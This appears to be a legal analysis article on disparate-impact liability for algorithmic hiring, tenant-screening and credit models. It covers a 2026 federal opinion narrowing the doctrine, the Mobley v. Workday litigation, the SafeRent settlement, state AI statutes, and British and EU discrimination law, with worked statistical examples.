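The Office did not conclude that the provisions were void. It adopted Scalia's suggestion in *Ricci* that disparate-impact law might survive as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. On this view, a racial gap is a clue to intent: an employer that insists on a pointless requirement that excludes Black applicants may well have a hidden motive, but the gap is no reason for suspicion if the requirement has a sensible purpose. *Callais* had just given another statute about discriminatory results a similar reading, and the Office cites it throughout.

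*Callais* does not establish that Congress lacks the power to ban unintended effects in private employment. The majority limited section 2 partly because Congress had used its power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which concerns intentional discrimination. But Congress can regulate private employers under its power over interstate commerce, which has no such restriction. It may forbid a useless hiring test because the test wastes talent, even if nobody meant any harm.

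The Office's remaining argument is Scalia's, that such a ban makes employers discriminate by race. *Callais* gives this some support, since Alito complained that lower courts had forced states to use race in drawing districts. But a judge had found that Louisiana probably needed a second mainly Black district, and Title VII demands nothing that direct of employers. It expressly does not require them to give a group preferential treatment because of an imbalance in the workforce.

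The Office considers three limits on disparate-impact claims essential, concerning the employer's justification, the cause of the disparity and the alternative practice. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white drivers apply for jobs at a haulage company. State law requires a special licence, which 480 of the Black applicants and 600 of the white applicants hold. The company rejects everyone without the licence, and its model recommends 240 of the remaining Black applicants and 400 of the remaining white applicants.

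#### A low bar for business necessity

The company would only have to show that its model is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, not that it serves a real business need. Courts would presume that common selection methods are related to the job, and an employer could lose only over an irrational or arbitrary practice with no plausible connection to the work. The Office's examples of methods that deserve this presumption include aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, both of which the Supreme Court ruled against in *Griggs*.

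Almost any fitted model would pass, because even a slight improvement over chance is "helpful". If the haulage company's scores have a correlation of 0.05 with safe driving, they explain 0.25 per cent of the variation between drivers (0.05 squared), and the company would do only slightly better with the model than by choosing applicants at random. A court following the Office would have no reason to ask whether such a small benefit justifies recommending 40 per cent of white applicants and 24 per cent of Black ones.

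The Office's complaint about the existing rules has more merit. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted jointly in 1978, an employer that defends a test by showing that scores predict job performance must document 34 "essential" items. That is a heavy burden for a small business, but a lighter one for the developer of a predictive model, who will normally have calculated many of the required statistics, such as the average and spread of the scores, while building the model.

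#### Strict causation

The plaintiff would have to show that the model itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. In the haulage example, the model recommends two-thirds of the white licence-holders but only half of the Black ones. If it had recommended two-thirds of both, it would have recommended 320 Black applicants instead of 240. The model therefore accounts for 80 of the overall difference of 160 recommendations, and the licence requirement accounts for the other 80.

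It is reasonable to hold the model responsible only for its own half. The greater difficulty is that the Office wants plaintiffs to state facts that plausibly establish causation when they file, before the company has to disclose anything. A rejected driver knows only about their own rejection. More than a year after suing, the plaintiffs in *Huskey v. State Farm* still did not know whether any of the tools existed. A judge who applied the Office's standard strictly might have dismissed their claim before they could find out.

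#### An equally effective alternative

The plaintiff would also need an alternative that serves the company's purposes just as well, after accounting for cost and other burdens. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the company wins. The Office reasons that an employer that rejects an equally good alternative may have wanted the disparity, while one that rejects a worse alternative probably did so because it was worse.

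This reasoning makes sense as a way to detect motive, but statistical noise makes the standard very hard to meet. Suppose the plaintiffs' expert builds a fairer model and tests both models on records of 2,000 past drivers. The company's model classifies 1,500 correctly and the expert's 1,490. The two disagree about 200 drivers. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and their totals would typically differ by about √200, or 14 drivers. Chance could easily explain the actual difference of 10, but that doesn't prove the models are equally good, so the company can call the matter debatable.

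*Callais* treats alternatives as easy to find, because modern software can generate millions of maps. Software can also train thousands of hiring models, but the expert needs training data. Census figures and election results are public, whereas the records of drivers' performance belong to the company. If courts also adopted the *Callais* rule against using race to draw an alternative map, the expert would have to train models without looking at race and check their racial effects afterwards. The Office does not ask for that rule in employment cases.

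The requirement could still help a plaintiff whose employer had found the alternatives itself. Suppose the haulage company trained twenty equally accurate models, nineteen of which recommended at least 300 Black applicants, and chose the one that recommended 240. If the company cannot explain its choice, it is in a similar position to the state in Alito's example, and a court could infer intent even without an incriminating e-mail. A designer who trained one model, never checked its effects and wanted only safe drivers would face little risk of liability. On the Office's reading, disparate-impact law is not meant to reach that designer.

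The Office's reasoning covers the traits listed in Title VII. The Office expressly excludes age discrimination claims, which rest on a different statute, because courts applying the Constitution review classifications by age less strictly than those by race. An older applicant could therefore still bring a claim based on effect even if courts accepted the entire opinion.

### The case for effect liability

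The text Congress enacted in 1991 is the best argument against the Office's reading. It says that an employer that "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact" is liable unless it shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The text does not mention motive. The law also bars employers from using business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination, which suggests that Congress saw the two claims as different wrongs. If disparate impact were only a way of proving intent, it would be odd to allow the defence against one claim but not the other.

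The Office's presumption that selection methods are job-related would also return to plaintiffs much of the burden of proof that Congress placed on employers in 1991. When the Office quotes the statute's requirement of an alternative practice, it adds in brackets the words "equally effective", which *Wards Cove* had used but Congress did not write into the statute.

Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a reply by the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson. They argue that the Office mischaracterises how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose. In their view, the law prevents employers from excluding groups without justification, and an employer can comply by dropping a requirement that serves no purpose, without preferring anyone by race.

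*Griggs* is another obstacle for the Office, because Duke Power lost despite a finding that it had not intended to discriminate. The Office answers that there was at least a serious risk of intent, given the company's history of segregation and the timing of its tests. It also points to the Court's use of Aesop's fable about a fox and a stork, who cannot both drink from the same vessel. Because the host in the fable wanted the guest to go hungry, the Office takes the reference as a sign that the Court was thinking of employers who hide their intent.

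Duke Power's conduct was suspicious, so the argument from history is fair. The argument from the fable is much weaker. Chief Justice Burger used the fable to explain that employers must offer the milk in a vessel that all job-seekers can use, and a guest who can't drink from the vessel stays hungry whatever the host intended. A lower court would also find it difficult to turn his emphasis on consequences into a rule about motive.

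Both sides rely on *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing case. Justice Kennedy warned that imposing liability solely because of a statistical disparity could raise serious constitutional questions, and the Office builds its limits on the safeguards he proposed. But Kennedy thought those safeguards would let liability for effects continue. He wrote that such claims also help to uncover disguised hostility and unconscious prejudice. He gave this as one reason for allowing the claims, and did not require every plaintiff to show such hostility or prejudice. The Supreme Court has not overruled the decision.

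In her *Callais* dissent, Kagan also argues from history that Congress may prohibit effects even where the Constitution prohibits only intent. After the Civil War, southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and other facially neutral rules to stop Black citizens from voting, and officials could usually give a neutral reason for each rule. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. In *City of Rome v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could ban voting practices with discriminatory effects because such practices can preserve the results of past discrimination and may conceal present discrimination.

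Requiring plaintiffs to prove intent may deter them from suing. According to Kagan, private plaintiffs filed 60 suits over diluted minority votes in the year before *Bolden* imposed that requirement and 10 in the year after. Discrimination in American elections is unlikely to have fallen by five-sixths in a year, so the requirement probably deterred valid claims as well as weak ones, though the figures do not show how many of the missing suits deserved to succeed.

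Civil rights advocates make a similar argument about algorithms. Rohit Chopra, then a member of the FTC, wrote in 2020 that direct evidence of discriminatory intent is hard to find and that the spread of machine learning made looking at effects more important. The FTC now rejects his position, replying that judges have decades of experience recognising pretexts.

Judges do have that experience, but mostly in comparing an employer's explanation with its conduct. When a model excludes people through a combination of variables that nobody chose, there may be no false explanation to expose. The stronger civil-rights argument is therefore that many harmful models involve no hidden motive. If disparate-impact law exists only to find such motives, it cannot help the people those models reject, even when an equally accurate model would have accepted them.

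### What the agencies have changed

Agencies have changed their own rules and stopped bringing certain cases. They have not changed the statutes, and they cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

| Area | Federal action | What a rejected applicant can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs (Title VII) | The Office of Legal Counsel narrowed its reading in June 2026, and the EEOC is withdrawing guidance | Sue over effects under the 1991 text |
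| Housing and mortgages (Fair Housing Act) | The housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its rules on discriminatory effects | Sue over effects under *Inclusive Communities* |
| Credit of all kinds (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | The credit regulator removed the effects test from 21 July 2026 | Sue, and ask the court to reject the regulator's reading |
| Federally funded bodies (Title VI) | The Justice Department rescinded its effects rules in December 2025 | Sue over intent only, as since 2001 |
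| Consumer markets (FTC Act) | The FTC gave up effects claims in August 2026 | Nothing under this Act, which private persons cannot enforce |

In employment, the EEOC began by rescinding its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 29 June 2026, so employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). On 29 October it revoked its guidance on using arrest and conviction records (Law360, *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*). The Office had criticised similar advice as inconsistent with its low bar for business necessity.

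The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review in October. The EEOC has acknowledged that withdrawal would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines, according to National Law Review. But at least one other agency, the federal personnel agency OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations on 31 July, citing the Office's opinion.

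A worker who wants to sue under Title VII must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can go to court even if the agency declines to pursue it. Housing applicants can sue directly. Lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's holding that the Fair Housing Act covers unintended effects, with or without the housing department's rules.

Effect liability is most vulnerable in credit, because the statute's wording supports it less. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court looked for language about an action's consequences. The Fair Housing Act forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and Title VII has a similar phrase about adversely affecting an employee's status. The credit statute only forbids creditors to "discriminate" on the basis of a protected trait. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in a separate opinion on 12 June 2026 that this wording covers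 only intentional discrimination, as the credit regulator had in its rule of 22 April.

There are also arguments that the credit statute covers effects. Some of the legislative history from 1976 suggests that Congress expected an effects test in credit, the federal rules recognised one for decades, and several trial courts have allowed claims based on effects. No appeals court has decided the question. The FTC dismisses the earlier rules by citing *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. But under the same principle, a judge who thinks the credit statute covers effects does not have to accept the regulator's opposite view in the new rule.

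The new rule may, however, also give lenders a defence they did not have before. The credit statute shields a lender that acts in good faith in conformity with an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A car lender could argue that it relied on the July change when it stopped checking its model for unintended effects, though it is debatable whether that counts as acting "in conformity" with the rule. If one of the pending challenges succeeds, the lender might still have this defence for loans it refused before the ruling.

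In a statement of 7 August 2026, the FTC disclaimed all discrimination claims under the FTC Act's ban on "unfair" practices, including claims of intentional discrimination, though it will still pursue intentional discrimination under the credit statute. From 2022, a majority of its members had argued that charging Black and Latino customers more could be an unfair practice, whatever the motive. They used the theory in settlements with car dealers, so no court ruled on it. A Texas court rejected a similar theory from the credit regulator in 2023. The FTC's statement does not bind the public or override any federal, state or local law, and a later Commission could withdraw it.

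In 2024 the FTC accused the car dealer Asbury Automotive of discriminating against Black and Latino customers. In 2025 it dropped the credit-discrimination charge, saying it had no evidence of intent and could have continued only on the basis of effects. Customers can still sue, but they lack the FTC's investigators and its power to demand records before suing. Losing that help may matter more to someone rejected by a model than any change in the legal test.

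Only Congress or the Supreme Court can end liability for effects alone under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, and states can keep their own versions either way. The Montgomery County schools case will give the justices a chance to comment on such liability, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the case could influence employment law. But the parents allege intentional discrimination, so a ruling for either side would not settle whether disparate impact without intent is enough for liability.

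## Who is liable: the company that built the model or the one that used it?

A rejected applicant who can sue over effects must still sue someone the statute covers. Title VII applies to employers and the federal credit statute to creditors, and neither mentions companies that write software. The company that used the model is therefore the obvious target. It can't escape a claim based on effect by saying it bought the model from someone else, since Duke Power had bought its aptitude tests too. Arshon Harper sued Sirius XM rather than iCIMS, which supplied its hiring software.

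But a deployer may know little about how its model works, and the designer may have sold the same model to hundreds of companies. There are four ways to hold the designer liable.

| Route | When it is available | What the designer must have known or wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent of the deployer | The deployer handed over part of its own decision | Nothing, if the claim is based on effect |
| Covered in its own right | The statute forbids an act, such as making housing unavailable, whoever does it | Nothing, if the claim is based on effect |
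| Aider | The designer helped a deployer to break the law | That the deployer was breaking the law |
| Statute written for developers | The state has passed one | Depends on the state |

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers that had turned him down. He alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, according to the law firm Proskauer (2024). Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let him file another.

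The new complaint gave more detail, which Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. While working as a contractor for Hewlett Packard, he applied for a job there with much the same requirements as his own, and the company rejected him. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50.

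In that order, dated 12 July 2024, Lin held that federal law could cover Workday as an agent. Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability all define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that a company becomes such an agent when an employer delegates to it something employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employer's criteria.

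Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and deletes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has not helped decide whom to hire. She also saw no reason to treat software differently from people. In an earlier case, an outside administrator had calculated pensions from mortality tables that gave men higher payments, and an appeals court held the administrator liable as the employer's agent. Under Workday's argument, Lin wrote, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

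Mobley also argued that Workday was an employment agency, which Title VII covers separately. Lin rejected this because an employment agency finds candidates for employers, but Mobley had found the jobs himself and encountered Workday's software only when he applied.

Workday relied mainly on a 1993 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents. Lin ruled that Workday had raised this point too late. She added that the appeals court had wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, a concern that does not apply to Workday. The Ninth Circuit has not ruled on her view that outside companies can be liable as agents.

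### A vendor that knows what its customers don't

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows, though its customers don't, that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew about the screening. Lin wrote that if the vendor was not covered either, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, and she thought Congress had included agents to close this kind of gap.

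This is a strong argument for covering designers, but the gap is narrower for claims based on effect. An employer that uses such a tool can be liable for its effects without knowing how it works, so the rejected graduates could still sue the employer.

A court could presume intent if the vendor had written the rule by hand, as with the earlier deduction for these colleges, but not merely because the vendor knew of a rule the software had learned.

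Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. She accepted that the software could plausibly infer from his college and graduation year that he was Black and over forty. But Mobley had argued only that Workday was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects, and in the Ninth Circuit awareness is not enough for disparate treatment. He may ask to restore the claims if Workday's files show that it intended to discriminate. Being an agent makes Workday subject to the statute but does not change what a plaintiff has to prove.

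### What a hundred rejections prove

Lin allowed the claims based on effect to proceed. She treated Workday's use of algorithmic screening tools as the specific practice being challenged, and inferred a disparity because Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs at many employers and got none. The speed and timing of some rejections suggested that software had made them, and Mobley had also alleged that Workday trained the software on biased data.

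That was enough to let the case continue, but it is weak evidence of discrimination. The news outlet Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024: more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting system and more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance of success, independently of the others, about 1 applicant in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. In a system this large, many people would have such a run by chance. For someone with a 2 per cent chance each time, the probability of 100 failures is 13 per cent. Mobley's rejections, like Harper's, also provide no information about other applicants.

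A good reason to sue the designer is that statistics from all the companies using a tool would cover many more applicants, and so be much better evidence, than statistics from one company. Suppose a tool recommends 30 per cent of white applicants and 20 per cent of Black applicants at every company that uses it, and each company has 40 applicants from each group. At one company, the 10-point gap is about one standard error, which could easily be chance. Across 50 such companies, it is more than seven standard errors. Separate lawsuits against the 50 companies might all fail for lack of evidence, even though one lawsuit against the designer would succeed.

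### One policy for many employers

Workday's customers choose which features to use and how to set them up, so it is debatable whether they all follow one practice. On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to go ahead together as a collective, a group lawsuit that people have to opt into. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* quotes her finding that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a unified policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, it did not matter at this stage that applicants had sought different jobs at different companies.

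Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay for the Stanford Law Review's online edition, writes that the collective may be the largest ever certified. In July 2025 Judge Lin expanded the collective to cover two features, Spotlight and Fetch, from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before. Workday could exclude a customer by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used the AI features to score or screen anyone.

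### The rulings of 2026

Workday then argued that the federal age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over unintended effects. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have taken that view. Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026). Workday pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to add applicants to the statute, and Lin replied that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. Workday also argued that a 2017 ruling in favour of applicants was no longer valid after *Loper Bright* because that ruling had deferred to a federal agency. Lin held that the ruling had not depended on deference.

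Workday asked to appeal this point immediately. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported in July that Lin refused because a mid-case appeal would not move the case forward. For now, an older applicant's right to sue over discriminatory effects depends on which court hears the claim.

On 22 June Lin ruled on Workday's argument that California's civil rights law doesn't apply when people outside California seek jobs outside California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin let the claims proceed because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its headquarters in the state. If other judges agree, a designer based in California could face claims under that state's law from applicants anywhere.

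Lin also held that Workday's liability under California law does not depend on its customers' liability. She relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. In 2024, Mobley had also accused Workday of aiding its customers' discrimination, but Lin dismissed that claim because he had neither identified an employer that discriminated nor alleged that Workday knew about the discrimination. A designer who is unaware of a disparity can therefore be liable as an agent, but not as an aider under this test.

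The June ruling also addressed a disability claim based on proxies. Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, joined the case after Mobley. In March Lin had dismissed her disability claim because the complaint did not explain how the software would disadvantage people with physical disabilities. The revised complaint alleged that the software could detect medical leave, gaps in employment and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Workday argued that these allegations went beyond the changes Lin had permitted. As Maatman and colleagues explain, Lin decided only that they were within those changes, and she let the claim go ahead. She did not rule on proxies, although news reports made it sound as if she had. She dismissed a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had never asked to add it.

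The applicants have had less success getting evidence. In a ruling that Law360 reported on 1 June, a judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday did have to produce some documents prepared for federal employment regulators, because they could show what it knew about demographic disparities. A designer that tests its model under its lawyers' direction may therefore be able to learn about a gap without giving plaintiffs the results. This makes audits less risky for designers but keeps the best evidence from the people the model rejected. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports Workday's public statement that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups. If Workday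 relied on those tests at trial, it would probably have to disclose them.

### Workday's case against a group lawsuit

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. The disputed features also came from two companies, which trained them on different data.

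Workday's most damaging argument is that most of the employers in the case never used the disputed features. In sworn statements, the plaintiffs describe applying to 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. They report the same results from both groups, either rejection or silence. Lin had reasoned in 2024 that Workday was the common factor in all of Mobley's rejections. That inference is much weaker if Workday is right about who used the features.

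However, the comparison does not show that the features are harmless. People who join a lawsuit about rejections have nearly all been rejected, so their statements would look alike even if the features had doubled the rejection rate. Testing whether the features cause harm would require comparing all applicants, including successful ones, at employers with and without the features.

Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective. Applicants would have difficulty knowing whether it did, because they don't see their scores. On age, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did no analysis because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. The lack of ages may be fixable, since age can be roughly estimated from graduation years, as the software could allegedly do. The lack of an opinion on causation is more serious for a claim based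 on effect. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Does an employer control software it can't inspect?

Even if the plaintiffs win in March, the agency theory could fail on appeal. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported it in 2024, but has since withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring. Chang argues that the withdrawal makes little difference, because Lin relied on the words of the statute. Title VII does not define "agent", and in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992) the Supreme Court held that such terms normally have their traditional common-law meaning. Judges who read the statute for themselves, as *Loper Bright* requires, should therefore reach the same result as Lin.

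Chang takes the common-law meaning from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law. An agency relationship has four elements:

1. The principal (here, the employer) agrees that the agent will act for it.
2. The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
3. The agent is subject to the principal's control.
4. The agent agrees, or simply does the work.

Control is the difficult element of agency to establish. An employer can't see Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run, so Workday could argue that it is an independent contractor. Chang answers that the principal needs only a right of control, even one it never uses. Employers keep that right, Chang argues, because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or cancel the contract. Under the *Restatement*, someone can also be an agent even if the principal has no right to control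 their professional judgment. For example, a lawyer is a client's agent even though the client can't dictate the lawyer's legal reasoning.

The comparison with professionals is convincing. The list of powers is less convincing, because a customer can also switch off a spreadsheet's features or cancel its subscription, yet Chang agrees with Lin that a spreadsheet's maker is not an agent. The two products differ in how much of the decision the employer has handed over, which Chang calls decisional weight. A searchable database of candidates has none, while software that rejects people before any human sees their applications has a great deal.

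Many products fall in between, because they rank applicants and leave the choice to a recruiter. Chang would treat the designer as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the ranking. Suppose recruiters at one company reject 98 of every 100 people the software ranks low, while those at another reject 60. The designer would be an agent of the first company and perhaps not of the second, although it sold both the same product and may not know how either uses it. This test is a sensible way to decide who made a given decision, but it helps Workday argue that no court can decide for hundreds of employers at once whether the designer was their agent.

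The test also leaves out designers who publish a model for anyone to download. An employer that runs such a model itself has delegated nothing to the publisher, so Chang would hold only the employer liable.

Chang rejects the objection, which software companies may raise, that liability as agents would cripple their industry. Staffing agencies have lived with such liability for decades, Chang replies, and Workday's contracts can settle whether Workday or the employer finally pays. That is fair, but a contract that makes employers pay would give the designer less reason to look for disparities. Chang also cites the agreement between Lin's orders, California's regulations and the plaintiffs' latest complaint as support. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because plaintiffs' lawyers naturally repeat a theory that has already worked.

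Some applicants have avoided the question of agency. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, the plaintiffs accuse a hiring-software company of compiling reports on applicants without their knowledge. They are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law, which regulate companies that compile reports on people. Neither law requires them to prove discriminatory intent or effect. If they win, applicants could get information they now lack, which could help later discrimination claims.

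### Tenant-screening scores

The Fair Housing Act can cover designers of tenant-screening software directly, since its ban on making a home unavailable because of race is not limited to landlords. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black renters in Massachusetts who used housing vouchers, sued SafeRent after landlords turned them down, allegedly because of its scores. According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, SafeRent argued that it only scored applicants and left the decision to landlords.

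On 26 July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley refused to dismiss the housing claims. She held that the Fair Housing Act covered SafeRent even though it is not a landlord, according to Cohen Milstein, the renters' law firm. The renters had adequately alleged that property owners relied solely on the score and that it had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic renters. Claims against a landlord also went ahead, so the renters could sue both the score's designer and its user. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* notes that the department had filed a statement arguing that the Act applies to screening companies. It filed the statement in January 2023, before the federal government turned against disparate-impact claims.

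The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the scores had an unjustified effect. SafeRent agreed to pay $2.3 million, and a judge approved the deal in November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). For five years, landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant does not use a housing voucher. The renters won a change in practice, but other designers can learn from the case only that they may be sued. Kelley's reasoning also depended on owners relying solely on the score. The designer would have a better defence if landlords also considered references and an interview.

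### State laws

States can bind designers more directly, and they disagree about both whom to cover and whether to require intent.

| State | Law | Whom it binds | Is intent required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026 | Developers and deployers | Yes |
| Illinois | Human Rights Act, with an amendment on AI in force since January 2026 | Employers | No |
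| California | Fair Employment and Housing Act, with regulations on automated decisions from October 2025 | Employers, their agents and aiders | Not for effect claims, but an aider must know of the violation |
| New Jersey | Law Against Discrimination, with a disparate-impact rule from December 2025 | Employers, landlords, lenders and others, and anyone who aids them | Not for effect claims |
| Colorado | Automated decision-making act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers | Not relevant to its main duties, which concern notice and records |

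The Texas act covers developers directly, so nobody has to prove that they were agents. But it prohibits only building or deploying a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. A modeller who keeps ZIP code for accuracy, knowing that it widens a racial gap, would probably be safe under the act, as under *Feeney*. A Texan can still sue an employer under Title VII over discriminatory effects.

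Illinois does nearly the reverse. Its amendment forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, whatever they intended, but is not addressed to the companies that design it. It also forbids employers to use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected class, without defining "proxy". In the earlier lending example, half of a ZIP code's weight came from its link to race and half from house prices. An Illinois court considering a similar hiring model would have to decide whether half is enough to make the ZIP code a proxy.

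California goes furthest in combining the two. Chang notes that its regulations define an agent as anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated decision system. This definition is close to Lin's test, and it means a designer of hiring software can be liable there for effects alone. New Jersey's rule also covers unintended effects, and in more areas of life, though the Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging it. A designer's main risk there is liability for aiding discrimination, which may depend on what the designer knew.

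Colorado's 2024 AI act would have gone further by requiring both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A large AI developer challenged the act in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the challenge, according to Holland & Knight (2026). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May, weeks before the act was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement.

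Colorado's new act drops the old one's framework for algorithmic discrimination (Ballard Spahr, 2026). It instead gives companies transparency and documentation duties when software materially influences important decisions, such as those about jobs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could still delay the act. If it takes effect, people in Colorado should find it easier to learn that a model influenced a decision about them, but they will need an ordinary civil rights law to challenge the model's discriminatory effects.

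## Do British and European law require intent?

In Britain and the European Union, a claimant who sues over a model does not have to prove that its designer or deployer meant to discriminate. The rule for indirect discrimination resembles the traditional American rule on disparate impact. Direct discrimination differs more from its American counterpart, disparate treatment. In a direct discrimination case, the judge asks why the defendant treated the claimant worse, and the reason can be the claimant's sex or race even if the defendant never wanted either to matter.

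### The swimming pool and the electricity meters

The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). Mr and Mrs James, both aged 61, went to a council swimming pool that was free for anyone over the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. She got in free and he had to pay 75 pence.

The Court of Appeal ruled against Mr James because the council only wanted to help pensioners, who tend to have less money. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the decision by three votes to two. The majority asked whether he would have got in free but for his sex. A woman his age, 61, did, so the council had treated him worse because he was a man, and its good motive made no difference.

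Massachusetts won in *Feeney* with a similar explanation, that it wanted to reward veterans. But Helen Feeney might also have lost a direct discrimination claim in Britain, because the veterans' preference disadvantaged many men too, whereas among swimmers aged 60 to 64 only men had to pay.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a less clear-cut practice in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company usually fixed its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In one mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, it put them six or seven metres up, where customers could hardly read them. The company said people there tampered with meters and stole electricity. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in the district and was not Roma, complained of discrimination.

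The Court held that Nikolova could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the discrimination was direct, which it would be if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. Nobody had to show that the company disliked Roma. The company had raised every meter in the district, including those of customers who had never tampered with one, and had offered little evidence of tampering. The Court thought these facts could suggest that the company was acting on a stereotype about Roma.

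A defendant's reasoning can therefore still be important evidence. A lender that adds a postcode to its model because "people there don't pay" is in a worse position than one whose software automatically selected the same postcode because it improved predictions.

### What a defendant can justify

A defendant can rarely justify direct discrimination. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the British judge Lady Hale, who wrote that however benign the motives, "the law admits of no defence". Age is the main exception, since British law allows a business to treat people differently by age if it does so proportionately. Most other traits have only narrow exceptions.

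Accuracy is not a defence either. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of *Test-Achats* (2011), in which the Court of Justice ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

Indirect discrimination is lawful if the defendant can justify it. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, divide the test into three questions:

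1. Does the defendant have a legitimate aim?
2. Is the practice an appropriate means, in the sense that it really helps to achieve the aim?
3. Is the practice necessary, or could the defendant achieve the aim in a less harmful way?

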